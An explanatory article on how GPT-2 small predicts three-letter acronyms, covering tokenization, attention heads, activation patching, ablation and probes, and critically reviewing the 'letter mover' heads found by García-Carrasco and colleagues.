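# How GPT-2 predicts acronyms, and how language models retrieve the first letter of a word

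## Tokens, attention heads and how a circuit is found

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, is weak by current standards, but researchers still use it as a test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) identifies the parts of GPT-2 small that turn three words into their initials, such as "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO".

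A person forms an acronym by looking at the first letter of each word, but GPT-2's input is a list of whole numbers. Each number stands for one token, an entry in a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words and single characters. The word " Slam", including the space before it, is one token, and nothing about its number indicates an S. The letter "S" by itself is a separate token with its own number. To begin the acronym of "Slam Quick Amp", the model has to get from the number for " Slam" to the number for "S", which has no visible connection with it. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by the same three researchers, uses prompts of this kind. The model receives "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ" and has to supply the A, although " Amp" is also a single token.

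This difficulty doesn't arise when the tokenizer separates a word's first letter from the rest. GPT-2 receives " Cane" as two tokens, " C" and "ane", so the capital letter is already there to copy.

### How text becomes tokens

GPT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to splitting words. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this for as many merges as the designer wants. In their toy example, the text consists of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The procedure learns to join "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", and also "e" with a final "r". It then splits "lower", which was not in the text, into "low" and "er". Common words end up as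 one symbol, and rarer ones stay in pieces. University of Washington lecturers teach this method as the universal way to learn a vocabulary of this kind today.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues built GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries from the 256 possible values of a byte. Each merge adds one entry, so nearly all the entries are merged pieces. They blocked merges between different categories of character, because otherwise the vocabulary filled up with variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They made an exception for spaces, which is why so many GPT-2 tokens begin with a space. The number assigned to each token is arbitrary. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) lists 262 for " the" and 379 for " at".

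The results can look haphazard. " Name" is one token, but " Cane" is two. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space before it but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. " C" and "C" are also different tokens, so even copying the C of " Cane" into an acronym requires the model to convert " C" to "C".

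### Layers, heads and the residual stream

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token position separately. That makes 144 heads in all. The usual shorthand for a head is its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 8.11 is head 11 in layer 8. (Descriptions of the model's size disagree slightly. Radford and colleagues reported 117 million parameters, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* gives 124 million for the same model.)

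The model first uses each token's number to look up a vector, a list of 768 numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. It adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization, the 12 heads of one layer update it like this:

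x′ = x + h₀(x) + h₁(x) + … + h₁₁(x)

and the MLP then adds an output of its own. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Only the attention heads move information between positions. The model needs them for acronyms because it predicts the first initial at the opening bracket, several positions after the word that determines it.

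A head's work divides into two parts. The query-key part, or QK, fixes where the information comes from. For the current position i and each position j up to and including i, the head computes a score

score(i, j) = xᵢ · W_QK · xⱼ

and converts the scores into positive weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. A head "attends" to a position when the weight there is large. The output-value part, or OV, fixes what the head writes once it attends somewhere. The head's output at position i is

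Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_OV · xⱼ

so each source vector passes through the same matrix W_OV, and the weights decide how much of each result goes into the total. Later positions get no weight at all, which means that information in GPT-2 only ever flows forward through the text.

Elhage and colleagues found an example of this in models with a single layer. When the current token is the fragment "R", the QK part of some heads makes them attend back to an earlier " Ralph", and the OV part then raises the probability of "alph". Neither part has access to spelling. Training produced matrices that link these particular token vectors. This link between a whole word and the fragment it starts with is close to what predicting an acronym requires.

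After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at each position by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 3 to all of them changes nothing. In GPT-2 the unembedding matrix is tied to the embedding matrix, meaning that it is the same matrix transposed (W_U = W_Eᵀ). The logit of "S" is therefore the dot product of the final vector with the embedding of "S", the vector that represents "S" when it appears in the input. To make the model write "S", some component has to add a vector that points in the direction of that embedding.

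Tying does not make unembedding the reverse of embedding, though. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a token's vector went straight to the output with no layers in between, the model could at best predict which token usually comes next, as "Obama" follows "Barack". With tied matrices it could not do even that properly, because a dot product is the same in either order. Layer normalization aside, favouring "Obama" after "Barack" would mean favouring "Barack" after "Obama" just as much, so the layers have to make the two predictions differ.

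Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. García-Carrasco and colleagues use this in their vulnerability paper to measure what a head h contributes to token k:

contribution = W_U[k] · h

This measure takes little compute and is often informative. It counts only the head's direct effect on the output, so a head that works by changing what later heads attend to can score close to zero.

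### Circuits in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for finding circuits in GPT-2 small. It studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of choosing the right name to end a sentence. For example, the right name after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The "name mover" heads carry out the last step by attending to the remaining name and copying it.

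Michael Hanna and colleagues followed in 2023 with a study of greater-than, a task in which the model completes a span of years and must pick an end year later than the start. The acronym study came next, tracing acronym prediction to eight heads, and was the first of these analyses to cover several predicted tokens in a row. Researchers did these analyses by hand, choosing each experiment in light of the previous one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated much of this work with an algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards, testing one connection at a time.

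### Activation patching

The main tool in these studies is activation patching. For example, the correct token after the prompt "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" is "L". Researchers run the model on a second prompt, with "Tandem" in place of "Lender", and save the output of one head, such as 8.11. They then run the model on the original prompt, replacing the output of head 8.11 with the saved one. If the lead of "L" over the other letters shrinks, the output of 8.11 depends on the third word, and the prediction depends on that output. Repeating this for all 144 heads shows where information about the third word travels.

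Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the original run into the altered one, and see whether "L" comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions answer different questions. Breaking the behaviour shows that the original output was necessary, while restoring it shows that the patched output was sufficient. If a behaviour needs two heads at once, breaking either one does damage, but restoring just one achieves nothing. If either head is enough by itself, breaking one has no effect because the other still works, while restoring one brings the behaviour back. A successful restoration does not mean that a late head produced the behaviour unaided, because its saved output already contains whatever earlier heads supplied to it.

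Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. The "Lender" and "Tandem" prompts have the same bracket and the same two letters after it, and in both the next token should be a capital letter. A component that responds only to these shared features produces much the same output in both runs, so swapping it changes little and the experiment misses it. García-Carrasco and colleagues partly address this by also altering the earlier words and the earlier letters in separate experiments, but the results still apply only to prompts like the ones tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that an inserted value may not fit the run it is placed in, and that the case for a circuit is strongest when it combines several interventions and also holds on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit.

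A small drop in performance after removing a head is poor evidence that the head doesn't matter, because other heads may compensate. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that do little until someone disables the name movers, and then take over the copying. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and removing the three main name movers lowers that lead by only 0.28 because eight backups compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually make up only part of the loss, so removing an important head still tends to have a visible effect.

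### Mean ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution without needing a second prompt. The crudest way is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual level of output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts.

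Mean ablation removes what varies in a head's output across the reference prompts and keeps what is common to them. For example, suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of every capital letter and a further 5 to the right one, and that 20 letters are each right equally often. Its average output adds 2.25 to each of those 20 letters, which keeps the general push towards capitals but loses the preference for the right letter. To test a whole circuit, researchers mean-ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task. A good score shows that the circuit is enough when combined with the averages, which may contribute a lot to the task, but not that it would be enough without them.

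A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the ablated outputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-evaluated the IOI circuit using outputs from other individual prompts instead of averages, and the circuit scored lower. The difference was statistically clear for whole components but not for the connections between them. The score also rose with the number of prompts in the average. An average of many outputs may not resemble any output the model really produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists this among the objections to mean ablation but uses the method anyway, on the grounds that the loss is tolerable.

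### Linear probes

Patching and ablation test whether the model uses a piece of information, while a linear probe tests whether it can be read from the model's vectors. To look for first letters, one could collect the residual stream vectors for many single-token words, label each with its word's first letter, and train a classifier with one weight vector w and one constant b per letter. For each vector x, the probe computes w · x + b for every letter and picks the letter with the highest result. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe predicts the right letter for words left out of its training data, then the vectors contain first-letter information that a linear readout can recover.

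A probe can also succeed just by memorizing which word has which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task in which the labels are random. If a probe learns the random labels just as well, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with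 1.4 for a random link. Further tests suggested that the depth information does help to direct attention, so calling it unused would be a little too strong. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a much larger model, Qwen3 14B. A linear readout often recovered a concept's parent category reasonably well, but editing along the same directions only weakly affected the model's predictions.

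A failed linear probe is also hard to interpret, because the vectors may still contain the information in a form that a linear probe misses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes across several languages.

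## The three-letter acronym test

To find the heads that produce an acronym, García-Carrasco and colleagues built 800 prompts that set GPT-2 small the same task and differ only in their words and letters. They used these prompts to run experiments on the model OpenAI had already trained, not to train it further. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used six published circuit analyses, including the analysis of this task, to test AI agents that do interpretability research.

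All 800 prompts follow one template, in which the vertical bars mark the boundaries between tokens:

`|The|C1|T1|C2|T2|C3|T3| (|A1|A2|A3|`

C1 is the token for the first word's capital letter and the space before it. T1 is the token for the rest of that word, and A1 is the first letter of the acronym. C2, T2 and A2 are the equivalents for the second word, and C3, T3 and A3 for the third.

### One prompt, token by token

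The study gives "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)" as an example. The model's input has eleven tokens, including the BOS token that marks the beginning of the sequence.

| Position | Token | Label | Correct next letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | BOS token | | |
| 1 | "The" | | |
| 2 | " W" | C1 | |
| 3 | "reck" | T1 | |
| 4 | " V" | C2 | |
| 5 | "ibe" | T2 | |
| 6 | " Z" | C3 | |
| 7 | "ipper" | T3 | |
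| 8 | " (" | | "W" (A1) |
| 9 | "W" | A1 | "V" (A2) |
| 10 | "V" | A2 | "Z" (A3) |

The final "Z" is not in the input, because the model only has to predict it. The other two letters are in the input, but the model has to predict them too. Information in GPT-2 only flows forward, so the "W" at position 9 can't influence the prediction at position 8, and a single run gives all three predictions.

The test always gives the model the correct earlier letters, even if it predicted them wrongly. If its top prediction after the bracket is "V" but the correct letter is "W", the next input token is still "W", and the model predicts the second letter from there. If GPT-2 wrote the acronym by itself, always taking its top choice, it would get the whole acronym right only when all three of these predictions were right. An average over letters doesn't show how often that happens.

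Nothing in the prompt asks for an acronym, either, but three capitalized words followed by an opening bracket make an abbreviation likely.

The capitals of the three words are always at positions 2, 4 and 6. From the position of each prediction, the right capital is six tokens back for the first letter, five for the second and four for the third, so a head that always attended the same distance back would find at most one of them. Tests on this template alone can't rule out a head that uses absolute positions, which could find all three.

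A later paper by the same researchers, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), explains why the layout is so rigid. Most patching and ablation experiments replace an output with one taken from other prompts at the same position. That requires prompts of equal length, and it works best if each position plays the same role in all of them. The paper describes the rigid layout as more a convenience than a strict requirement, since other researchers have found the same circuit with different templates.

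### Choosing the nouns and the acronyms

The words come from Desi Quintans's *The Great Noun List* (2013), a public list of 6,775 frequently used common nouns. Quintans checked it line by line, kept mostly singular forms, and left out names of people and countries. García-Carrasco and colleagues kept a noun only if GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into exactly two tokens, the first containing only the preceding space and the capital letter, as it does with " Cane". They excluded " Name", which doesn't split this way. They could have forced it to split into " N" and "ame", but they wanted the model to receive words tokenized as they were during training.

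Only 381 nouns, or 5.6% of the list, passed. The rest include words that are a single token, words that split later than the first letter, and words whose remainder is more than one token.

Of the 26³ = 17,576 possible sequences of three capital letters, the researchers kept the 2,740 that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into three separate letters. Some of the others, such as "ABC", are single tokens. If the researchers had included these, the model could have given the whole acronym in one step, and a comparison between single letters would have missed it.

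They then dropped every sequence containing X, Q or U, because few common nouns start with these letters. This removed 58% of the 2,740 sequences that had passed the tokenizer filter, leaving 1,154. Among all 17,576 three-letter sequences, only 31% contain at least one of these letters. The difference is probably mostly due to byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent combinations of letters. Combinations with Q or X are rare, so they tend to stay split into several tokens.

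To make a prompt, the researchers picked an acronym at random and then a random noun for each of its letters. If the 381 nouns were spread evenly over the 23 remaining letters, there would be about 17 for each letter and several thousand ways to fill each acronym. The researchers stopped at 800 prompts to limit the computation, and pointed out that the greater-than study had used only 490.

García-Carrasco and colleagues arrive at 1,154 acronyms, but then describe sampling from "the 152 possible acronyms". Both numbers also appear in the published conference version, with no explanation of the difference. They may have applied another filter without mentioning it, or one of the numbers may be left over from an earlier draft. The number affects how varied the test is. With 152 acronyms to draw from, each would appear about five times among the 800 prompts. With 1,154, the prompts would contain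 about 580 different acronyms, most of them only once or twice. The nouns vary in either case, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine the main results, but anyone rebuilding the dataset from the description would have to guess which number to use.

### What the model has to do

Because of the noun filter, the first letter of every word in this dataset is a separate token. To predict the "W" of "WVZ", the model has to find the token " W" and produce the token "W", so it never has to identify the first letter of a longer token.

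The model still has to pick the right one of three capitals at each step and convert " W" to "W". But it needs no knowledge of spelling beyond the link between the two forms of each letter. In principle, it could ignore "reck", "ibe" and "ipper" except as a sign of where one word ends and the next begins.

The dataset therefore tests a narrower ability than acronym prediction in general. A circuit found with the 800 prompts copies letters that the tokenizer has already separated. Showing that the same heads also handle whole-word tokens would require separate evidence. García-Carrasco and colleagues used single-token words such as " Amp" only in their later work on vulnerabilities.

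### Rare acronyms and synthetic words

A language model may have memorized common acronyms. GPT-2 could complete "The Central Processing Unit (" with "CPU" just because the phrase and its abbreviation often occur together in its training text. That would reveal little about how the model gets letters from the words in the prompt.

"Wreck Vibe Zipper" avoids this, since the phrase means nothing and hardly anyone has had a reason to abbreviate it. The tokenizer filter also helps. Letter sequences that the tokenizer leaves in three pieces tend to have been rare in the text used to build its vocabulary, so the filter removes many familiar acronyms before the nouns are chosen at random. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the model can't have trained on these samples. Random choice makes that very unlikely rather than impossible, but this is good enough for 800 prompts. The drawback is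 that the dataset contains hardly any acronyms that people use. With "Central Processing Unit", the model might both copy letters and draw on memory, and we can't tell from rare acronyms how much each would contribute.

The researchers also tested whether the choice of nouns mattered. They made synthetic words by taking a random capital letter with a space before it and adding one to three random tokens that contain only lowercase letters. For example, " B", "ipper" and "reck" would form "Bipperreck". They report the same results as with the nouns.

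They offer this check to address the difference between nouns and adjectives, but it covers more than that. A synthetic word usually has no meaning, so the model can't be relying on what the words refer to. Its tokens may also form a combination that the tokenizer would never produce, which suggests that the behaviour depends less on natural splits than the noun filter assumes. And a synthetic word takes up two to four tokens instead of always two. If the lengths varied within a prompt, the second and third capitals would no longer be at fixed positions, and a rule based on absolute position would start to fail.

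The paper reports the result in half a sentence, with no scores, no number of prompts and no list of which experiments the researchers repeated. The result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence on any particular point. The main restriction also remains, because every synthetic word still begins with a separate capital letter.

### The logit difference

To score a prediction, García-Carrasco and colleagues compare the logit of the correct letter with the highest logit among the wrong ones:

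logit_diffᵢ = logit(aᵢ) − max logit(l), taken over all l in L except aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the correct i-th letter and L is the set of 26 capital letters. Suppose the correct letter after the bracket is "W", with a logit of 15, while "V" has 13.2 and every other capital has less. The logit difference is then 1.8. If "V" had 16 instead, the difference would be −1. The difference is positive only when the correct letter has a higher logit than all 25 others.

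The metric excludes tokens outside L. The score could be high even if GPT-2 was most likely to follow the bracket with a lowercase word, as long as "W" was more likely than the other capitals. A component that raises all 26 letters equally, and so makes the model more likely to write an acronym, does not change the score. Heimersheim and Nanda count this as an advantage because it lets researchers study one part of a behaviour while holding the rest constant. As with patching, the drawback is that researchers can miss whatever makes the model write a capital letter at all.

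Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit differences to probabilities because components add to logits directly. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when a different token has the highest logit. A head that increases the logit lead of "W" from 1 to 3 changes the logit difference but not the accuracy.

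Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage to the model may also increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, which can look like an improvement. They advise checking the two logits separately. The acronym metric limits this problem somewhat because it always uses the wrong letter with the highest logit. If an intervention lowers only the logit for "V", the score stops rising once another wrong letter has a higher logit.

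### What an average of 2.22 means

Across all prompts and all three letters, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 2.22. A logit difference between two tokens is the logarithm of the odds between them, an identity that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also uses in its work on patching. A difference of 2.22 therefore gives the correct letter odds of e^2.22, or about 9.2 to 1, against its strongest rival. As a share of the probability that the two letters have between them, that is

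1 / (1 + e^(−2.22)) ≈ 0.902

García-Carrasco and colleagues get the same number but mislabel it as an average "probability difference" of about 90.2%. The difference between the two shares is 0.902 − 0.098, or about 0.80. The difference between the two actual probabilities could be almost anything below that, depending on how much probability goes to other tokens. If "W" has 46% and "V" has 5%, the odds are 9.2 to 1 and the difference is 41 percentage points. If they have 9.2% and 1%, the odds are the same but the difference is about 8 points.

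The 0.902 figure is also not the correct letter's share of the probability among all 26 capitals. That share would be close to 90% if only one wrong letter had more than negligible probability, but 27% if all 25 wrong letters were tied at 2.22 below the correct one.

The average logit difference of 2.22 also doesn't show how the scores are spread. It would be the same if half the predictions had a logit difference of 5.44 and the other half −1, and the model would then be wrong half the time. So the average alone doesn't establish that GPT-2 does the task reliably, although the paper offers it as quantitative evidence that it does.

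The later paper on extracting circuits, which uses the same dataset, fills part of this gap. García-Carrasco and colleagues report the third-letter accuracy of two cut-down versions of GPT-2 small. One scores 99.92%, which is 9.28 percentage points above the full model, and the other scores 78.64%, which is 12 points below it, so the full model's accuracy is about 90.6%. Its closeness to 90.2% is a coincidence, because the 90.6% counts correct predictions while the 90.2% is converted from an average margin. The 90.6% also covers only the third letter, when the prompt already contains the first two correct letters. Still, choosing at random among the three capitals in the prompt would be right only about a third of the time, so on that letter GPT-2 small is clearly doing much more than repeating one of them.

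## The heads that copy the letter

To complete the acronym in "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", GPT-2 small has to use the letter in the token " L". It makes its prediction four tokens later, at "K", so some part of the model has to move information about the letter between those positions. García-Carrasco and colleagues used activation patching to find the attention heads that do this, then examined the heads' weights.

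### Resampling the current word

To trace the L through the model, the researchers replaced "Lender" with another random noun, such as "Tandem", then patched the residual stream from this run into the original run, one position and one layer at a time. For example, patching C3 before layer 3 replaces everything the model has computed so far about " L" with what it computed about " T". They did the same for the first and second letters, each time replacing the word that supplies the letter.

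Patching Ci in the early layers lowered the logit difference by up to about 5. The intact model's average is only 2.22, so a drop this large puts a wrong letter clearly ahead. Deleting the L would probably lower the difference less, because the patch also supplies a T, which the model can carry to the end of the prompt as it would have carried the L.

From layer 8 on, the sensitive position shifts from Ci to A(i−1), the token just before the letter the model has to predict. This token is "K" for the third letter and the opening bracket for the first. So the L stays at its own word for roughly the first eight of the twelve layers before the model starts to move it. García-Carrasco and colleagues mention no similar effect at Ti, the position of "ender".

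They then patched the output of each attention head separately. Four heads mattered for all three letters: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. Each of the last four layers contains one of them, which is consistent with a transfer that starts in layer 8 and continues to the end. Patching the MLPs had little effect in this experiment, but the task may still need them.

Patching these heads hurt the prediction of the third letter more than that of the first. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater confidence in the third letter. By then it has already received two letters of the acronym, so the correct answer has a larger lead before patching and can fall further. The larger drop therefore doesn't mean that the heads contribute a larger share of the third prediction.

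### Where the four heads attend

Head 8.11 has the clearest attention pattern. From A(i−1), it attends mostly to Ci, so at "K" in the example it attends mostly to " L". García-Carrasco and colleagues named the four heads "letter mover heads" because they seem to pick up the letter at Ci and use it for the prediction.

The attention patterns of heads 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 are noisier. On average, each attends more to the right capital than to the other two, but also attends to other tokens. Heads 9.9 and 10.10 give a lot of attention to T(i−1), the rest of the previous word, which is "nee" when the model is about to predict L. The researchers' explanation is that these heads, especially 10.10, also pass on information about the previous capital.

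Haklay and colleagues summarize what the letter movers do with a more familiar acronym, CEO. After "CE", the heads attend to the "O" in "Officer" and copy it. This requires the "O" to be a separate token, as each capital is in the 800 prompts.

Attention alone can't show what a head does with the token it attends to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which attends to an earlier word when the model is about to repeat it and lowers that word's score. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and 10.7 lowers its score. We couldn't tell from the attention pattern of 8.11 alone whether it raised the score of "L", lowered it or did something unrelated to the letter.

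### What the heads write when they attend to a letter

García-Carrasco and colleagues looked for the answer in the heads' weights, using the full OV circuit that Elhage and colleagues had introduced. For one head and the token " W", the test works like this:

1. Look up the embedding of " W", a vector of 768 numbers.
2. Multiply it by the head's value matrix, which reduces it to 64 numbers, and then by the head's output matrix, which expands it to 768 again. The result is what the head would write if it gave " W" all of its attention and the position contained nothing except this embedding.
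3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives the amount that the head would add to the logit of every token in the vocabulary.
4. Keep the amounts for the 26 capital letters, and repeat the procedure for the other 25 source letters.

Written as one formula, the entry for source token s and output token t is

M(s, t) = W_U[t] · W_OV · W_E[s]

where W_OV combines the value and output matrices. With one row per source letter and one column per output letter, the entries form a 26-by-26 table. The diagonal contains the cells in which the two letters match. If attending to " W" adds 2 to the logit of "W" and about 0.3 to every other letter, and the other rows look similar, then the diagonal stands out and the head copies letters. A positive diagonal is not enough. A head that added 2 to every letter, whatever the source, would have one too, but it wouldn't favour the right letter.

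Elhage and colleagues tried several ways of measuring whether a head copies and didn't consider any of them decisive. They mostly relied on the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, which are positive when certain combinations of tokens raise their own scores. But a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the scores of some individual tokens. They also suggested counting how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's.

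In the acronym study, García-Carrasco and colleagues checked for the diagonal by eye in four tables, which cover source and output letters with and without a preceding space. For head 8.11 alone, they found only a slight diagonal, and only when the source letter had a preceding space. They concede that at first sight the tables support no other conclusion. When they added up the tables of all four letter movers, the diagonal became clear, again only for source letters with a preceding space, which are the tokens that the heads attend to in the acronym prompts.

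Adding the tables makes sense because the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream. But it assumes that all four heads give the letter their full attention, which the noisier heads don't. The sum also doesn't show how much each head contributes. Suppose each head's table has a diagonal of strength a, plus random variation of typical size σ in every cell. If the variation is independent between heads, the sum has a diagonal of 4a but variation of only 2σ, so the diagonal is twice as large relative to the variation. The clear result could therefore come from four heads whose diagonals are each as faint as 8.11's, or mostly from one or two strong heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues present a separate table only for 8.11, and they don't report how many of the 26 letters have their largest entry on the diagonal.

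The diagonal appears in both tables whose source letters have a space. Presumably these two tables differ in whether the output letter has a space. If so, attending to " W" raises both "W" and " W", and the model would need something else, perhaps the bracket, to rule out " W". The logit difference can't show this because it compares only letters without a space.

Heads in GPT-2 small tend to treat related tokens alike. McDougall and colleagues looked at cases where head 10.7 strongly suppressed the token it attended to but suppressed another token even more. In 90% of these cases, the two tokens were closely related. For example, the other token was the plural, a version with different capitalization, or the same word with a space added or removed. Elhage and colleagues found that copying heads also boost similar tokens to some extent. If the letter movers work the same way, they need no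 special mechanism to turn " W" into "W".

The missing diagonal for source letters without a space is more surprising, because a head that copied any token it attended to should also turn "W" into "W". Not copying these letters may help with acronyms. By the third prediction, the prompt already contains "C" and "K" as parts of the acronym, and a head that copied unspaced capitals might repeat them. García-Carrasco and colleagues don't discuss this, and the missing diagonal may just result from how the test represents its source letters.

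### Why the diagonal of 8.11 might be faint

Patching identifies head 8.11 as important, and the researchers call it the main letter mover, yet its weights show surprisingly little copying.

One likely reason is that the test starts from raw embeddings. Head 8.11 is in layer 8, and by then eight layers have added their outputs to the vector at Ci. The original embedding is still part of the sum, unless an earlier layer has cancelled it, but the head may get most of its information from those outputs.

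Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their IOI study. They took the residual stream at each name in their sentences after the first MLP and multiplied it by the OV matrix of a name mover head. They then applied the final layer normalization and the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for all three name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for the average head. This test is demanding because it ranks the name against the whole vocabulary and not just against 25 other letters.

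The first MLP seems to matter a lot in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated it, the average logit difference on the IOI task changed sign, so the model favored the wrong name. When McDougall and colleagues removed the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's average loss, a measure of its prediction error, fell slightly over 3,000 documents, from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers apparently get their information about the current token from the first MLP's output, which McDougall and colleagues call the "effective embedding". With the effective embedding as input, a single head can have a very clear diagonal. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that head 10.7 suppresses most.

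Studies of this kind often start after the first MLP. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, did so to find heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", and *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes a similar score. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, also applied the first MLP in every model they studied except Llama-3.1 70B, where the results were better without it. García-Carrasco and colleagues do not report running their test this way. Doing so would be easy and could show whether 8.11 copies weakly or the test gave it the wrong input. It might also produce a diagonal for letters without a space.

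Even the effective embedding leaves out layers 1 to 7. These layers may rewrite the letter in a form that head 8.11 can read, or bring in information from neighbouring tokens.

Alternatively, 8.11 may affect the prediction partly through later heads. The OV test measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, whereas patching also captures its effects through later layers. What 8.11 writes at A(i−1) could influence where 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 attend, or what they write. McDougall and colleagues found that the heads in layers 0 to 8, except 8.10, have small direct effects on the model's loss on web text, while many later heads have much larger ones. But acronyms make up very little of that text, so a head could have a strong direct effect on acronym predictions and still hardly change the average loss.

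### Attention and the score of the letter

García-Carrasco and colleagues also measured the output of head 8.11 on the acronym prompts. For each prediction, they projected this output onto the direction of the correct letter and compared the result with the head's attention to Ci. The more the head attended to Ci, the more it added to the score of Ai.

In this experiment, the head receives the vector the model has built up at Ci by layer 8, not a raw embedding. The experiment also shows that 8.11 has some direct effect on the letter's score, so the head doesn't work only through later heads. The difference from the weight test suggests that the faint diagonal in that test is due more to the test's input than to the head.

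The result would be stronger if the plot also showed the scores of the other letters. With only the correct letter, it can't rule out that 8.11 raises the score of every capital letter whenever it attends to any capital. The patching results make this unlikely, because replacing the output of 8.11 lowered the logit difference, and raising all the letters equally would leave that difference unchanged.

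Wang and colleagues had used the same method for the IOI name movers. Across 500 examples, the correlation between a head's attention to a name and the score it wrote for that name was above 0.81. They measured this for both the right and the wrong name, and found that the heads copied whichever name they attended to. The acronym study gives no correlation for 8.11 and shows no such plot for the other three letter movers. For those three, the evidence for copying is the patching results, their noisier attention patterns and their share of the summed table.

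| Head | Attention from A(i−1) | OV test | Role in the IOI circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.11 | Mostly Ci | Slight diagonal | None |
| 9.9 | Ci more than other capitals, but also T(i−1) | Only as part of the sum | Name mover |
| 10.10 | Ci more than other capitals, but also T(i−1) | Only as part of the sum | Backup name mover |
| 11.4 | Ci more than other capitals, noisy | Only as part of the sum | None |

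### The same heads in other tasks

Two of the four letter movers also belong to the IOI circuit. Head 9.9 is one of the circuit's three name movers, along with 9.6 and 10.0. Head 10.10 is one of its eight backup name movers, and one of the four backups that most resemble the regular name movers in what they attend to and write.

This suggests that 9.9 and 10.10 are general copying heads. In a sentence with names, they attend to a name and raise its score, and in an acronym prompt, they do the same with a capital letter. If so, the labels "letter mover" and "name mover" reflect the researchers' choice of prompts more than the heads themselves.

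The overlap is only weak evidence for this. All 11 name movers and their backups are in layers 9 to 11, where heads that write directly to the output are common. Four heads picked at random from layers 8 to 11 would include at least two of these 11 about 22% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the heads seem to do the same thing in both tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested the heads on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Most of the name movers and backups raised the score of the correct next token in the repeated half, which contains no grammar and usually no names. The researchers took this as a sign that the heads help to predict tokens from context more generally.

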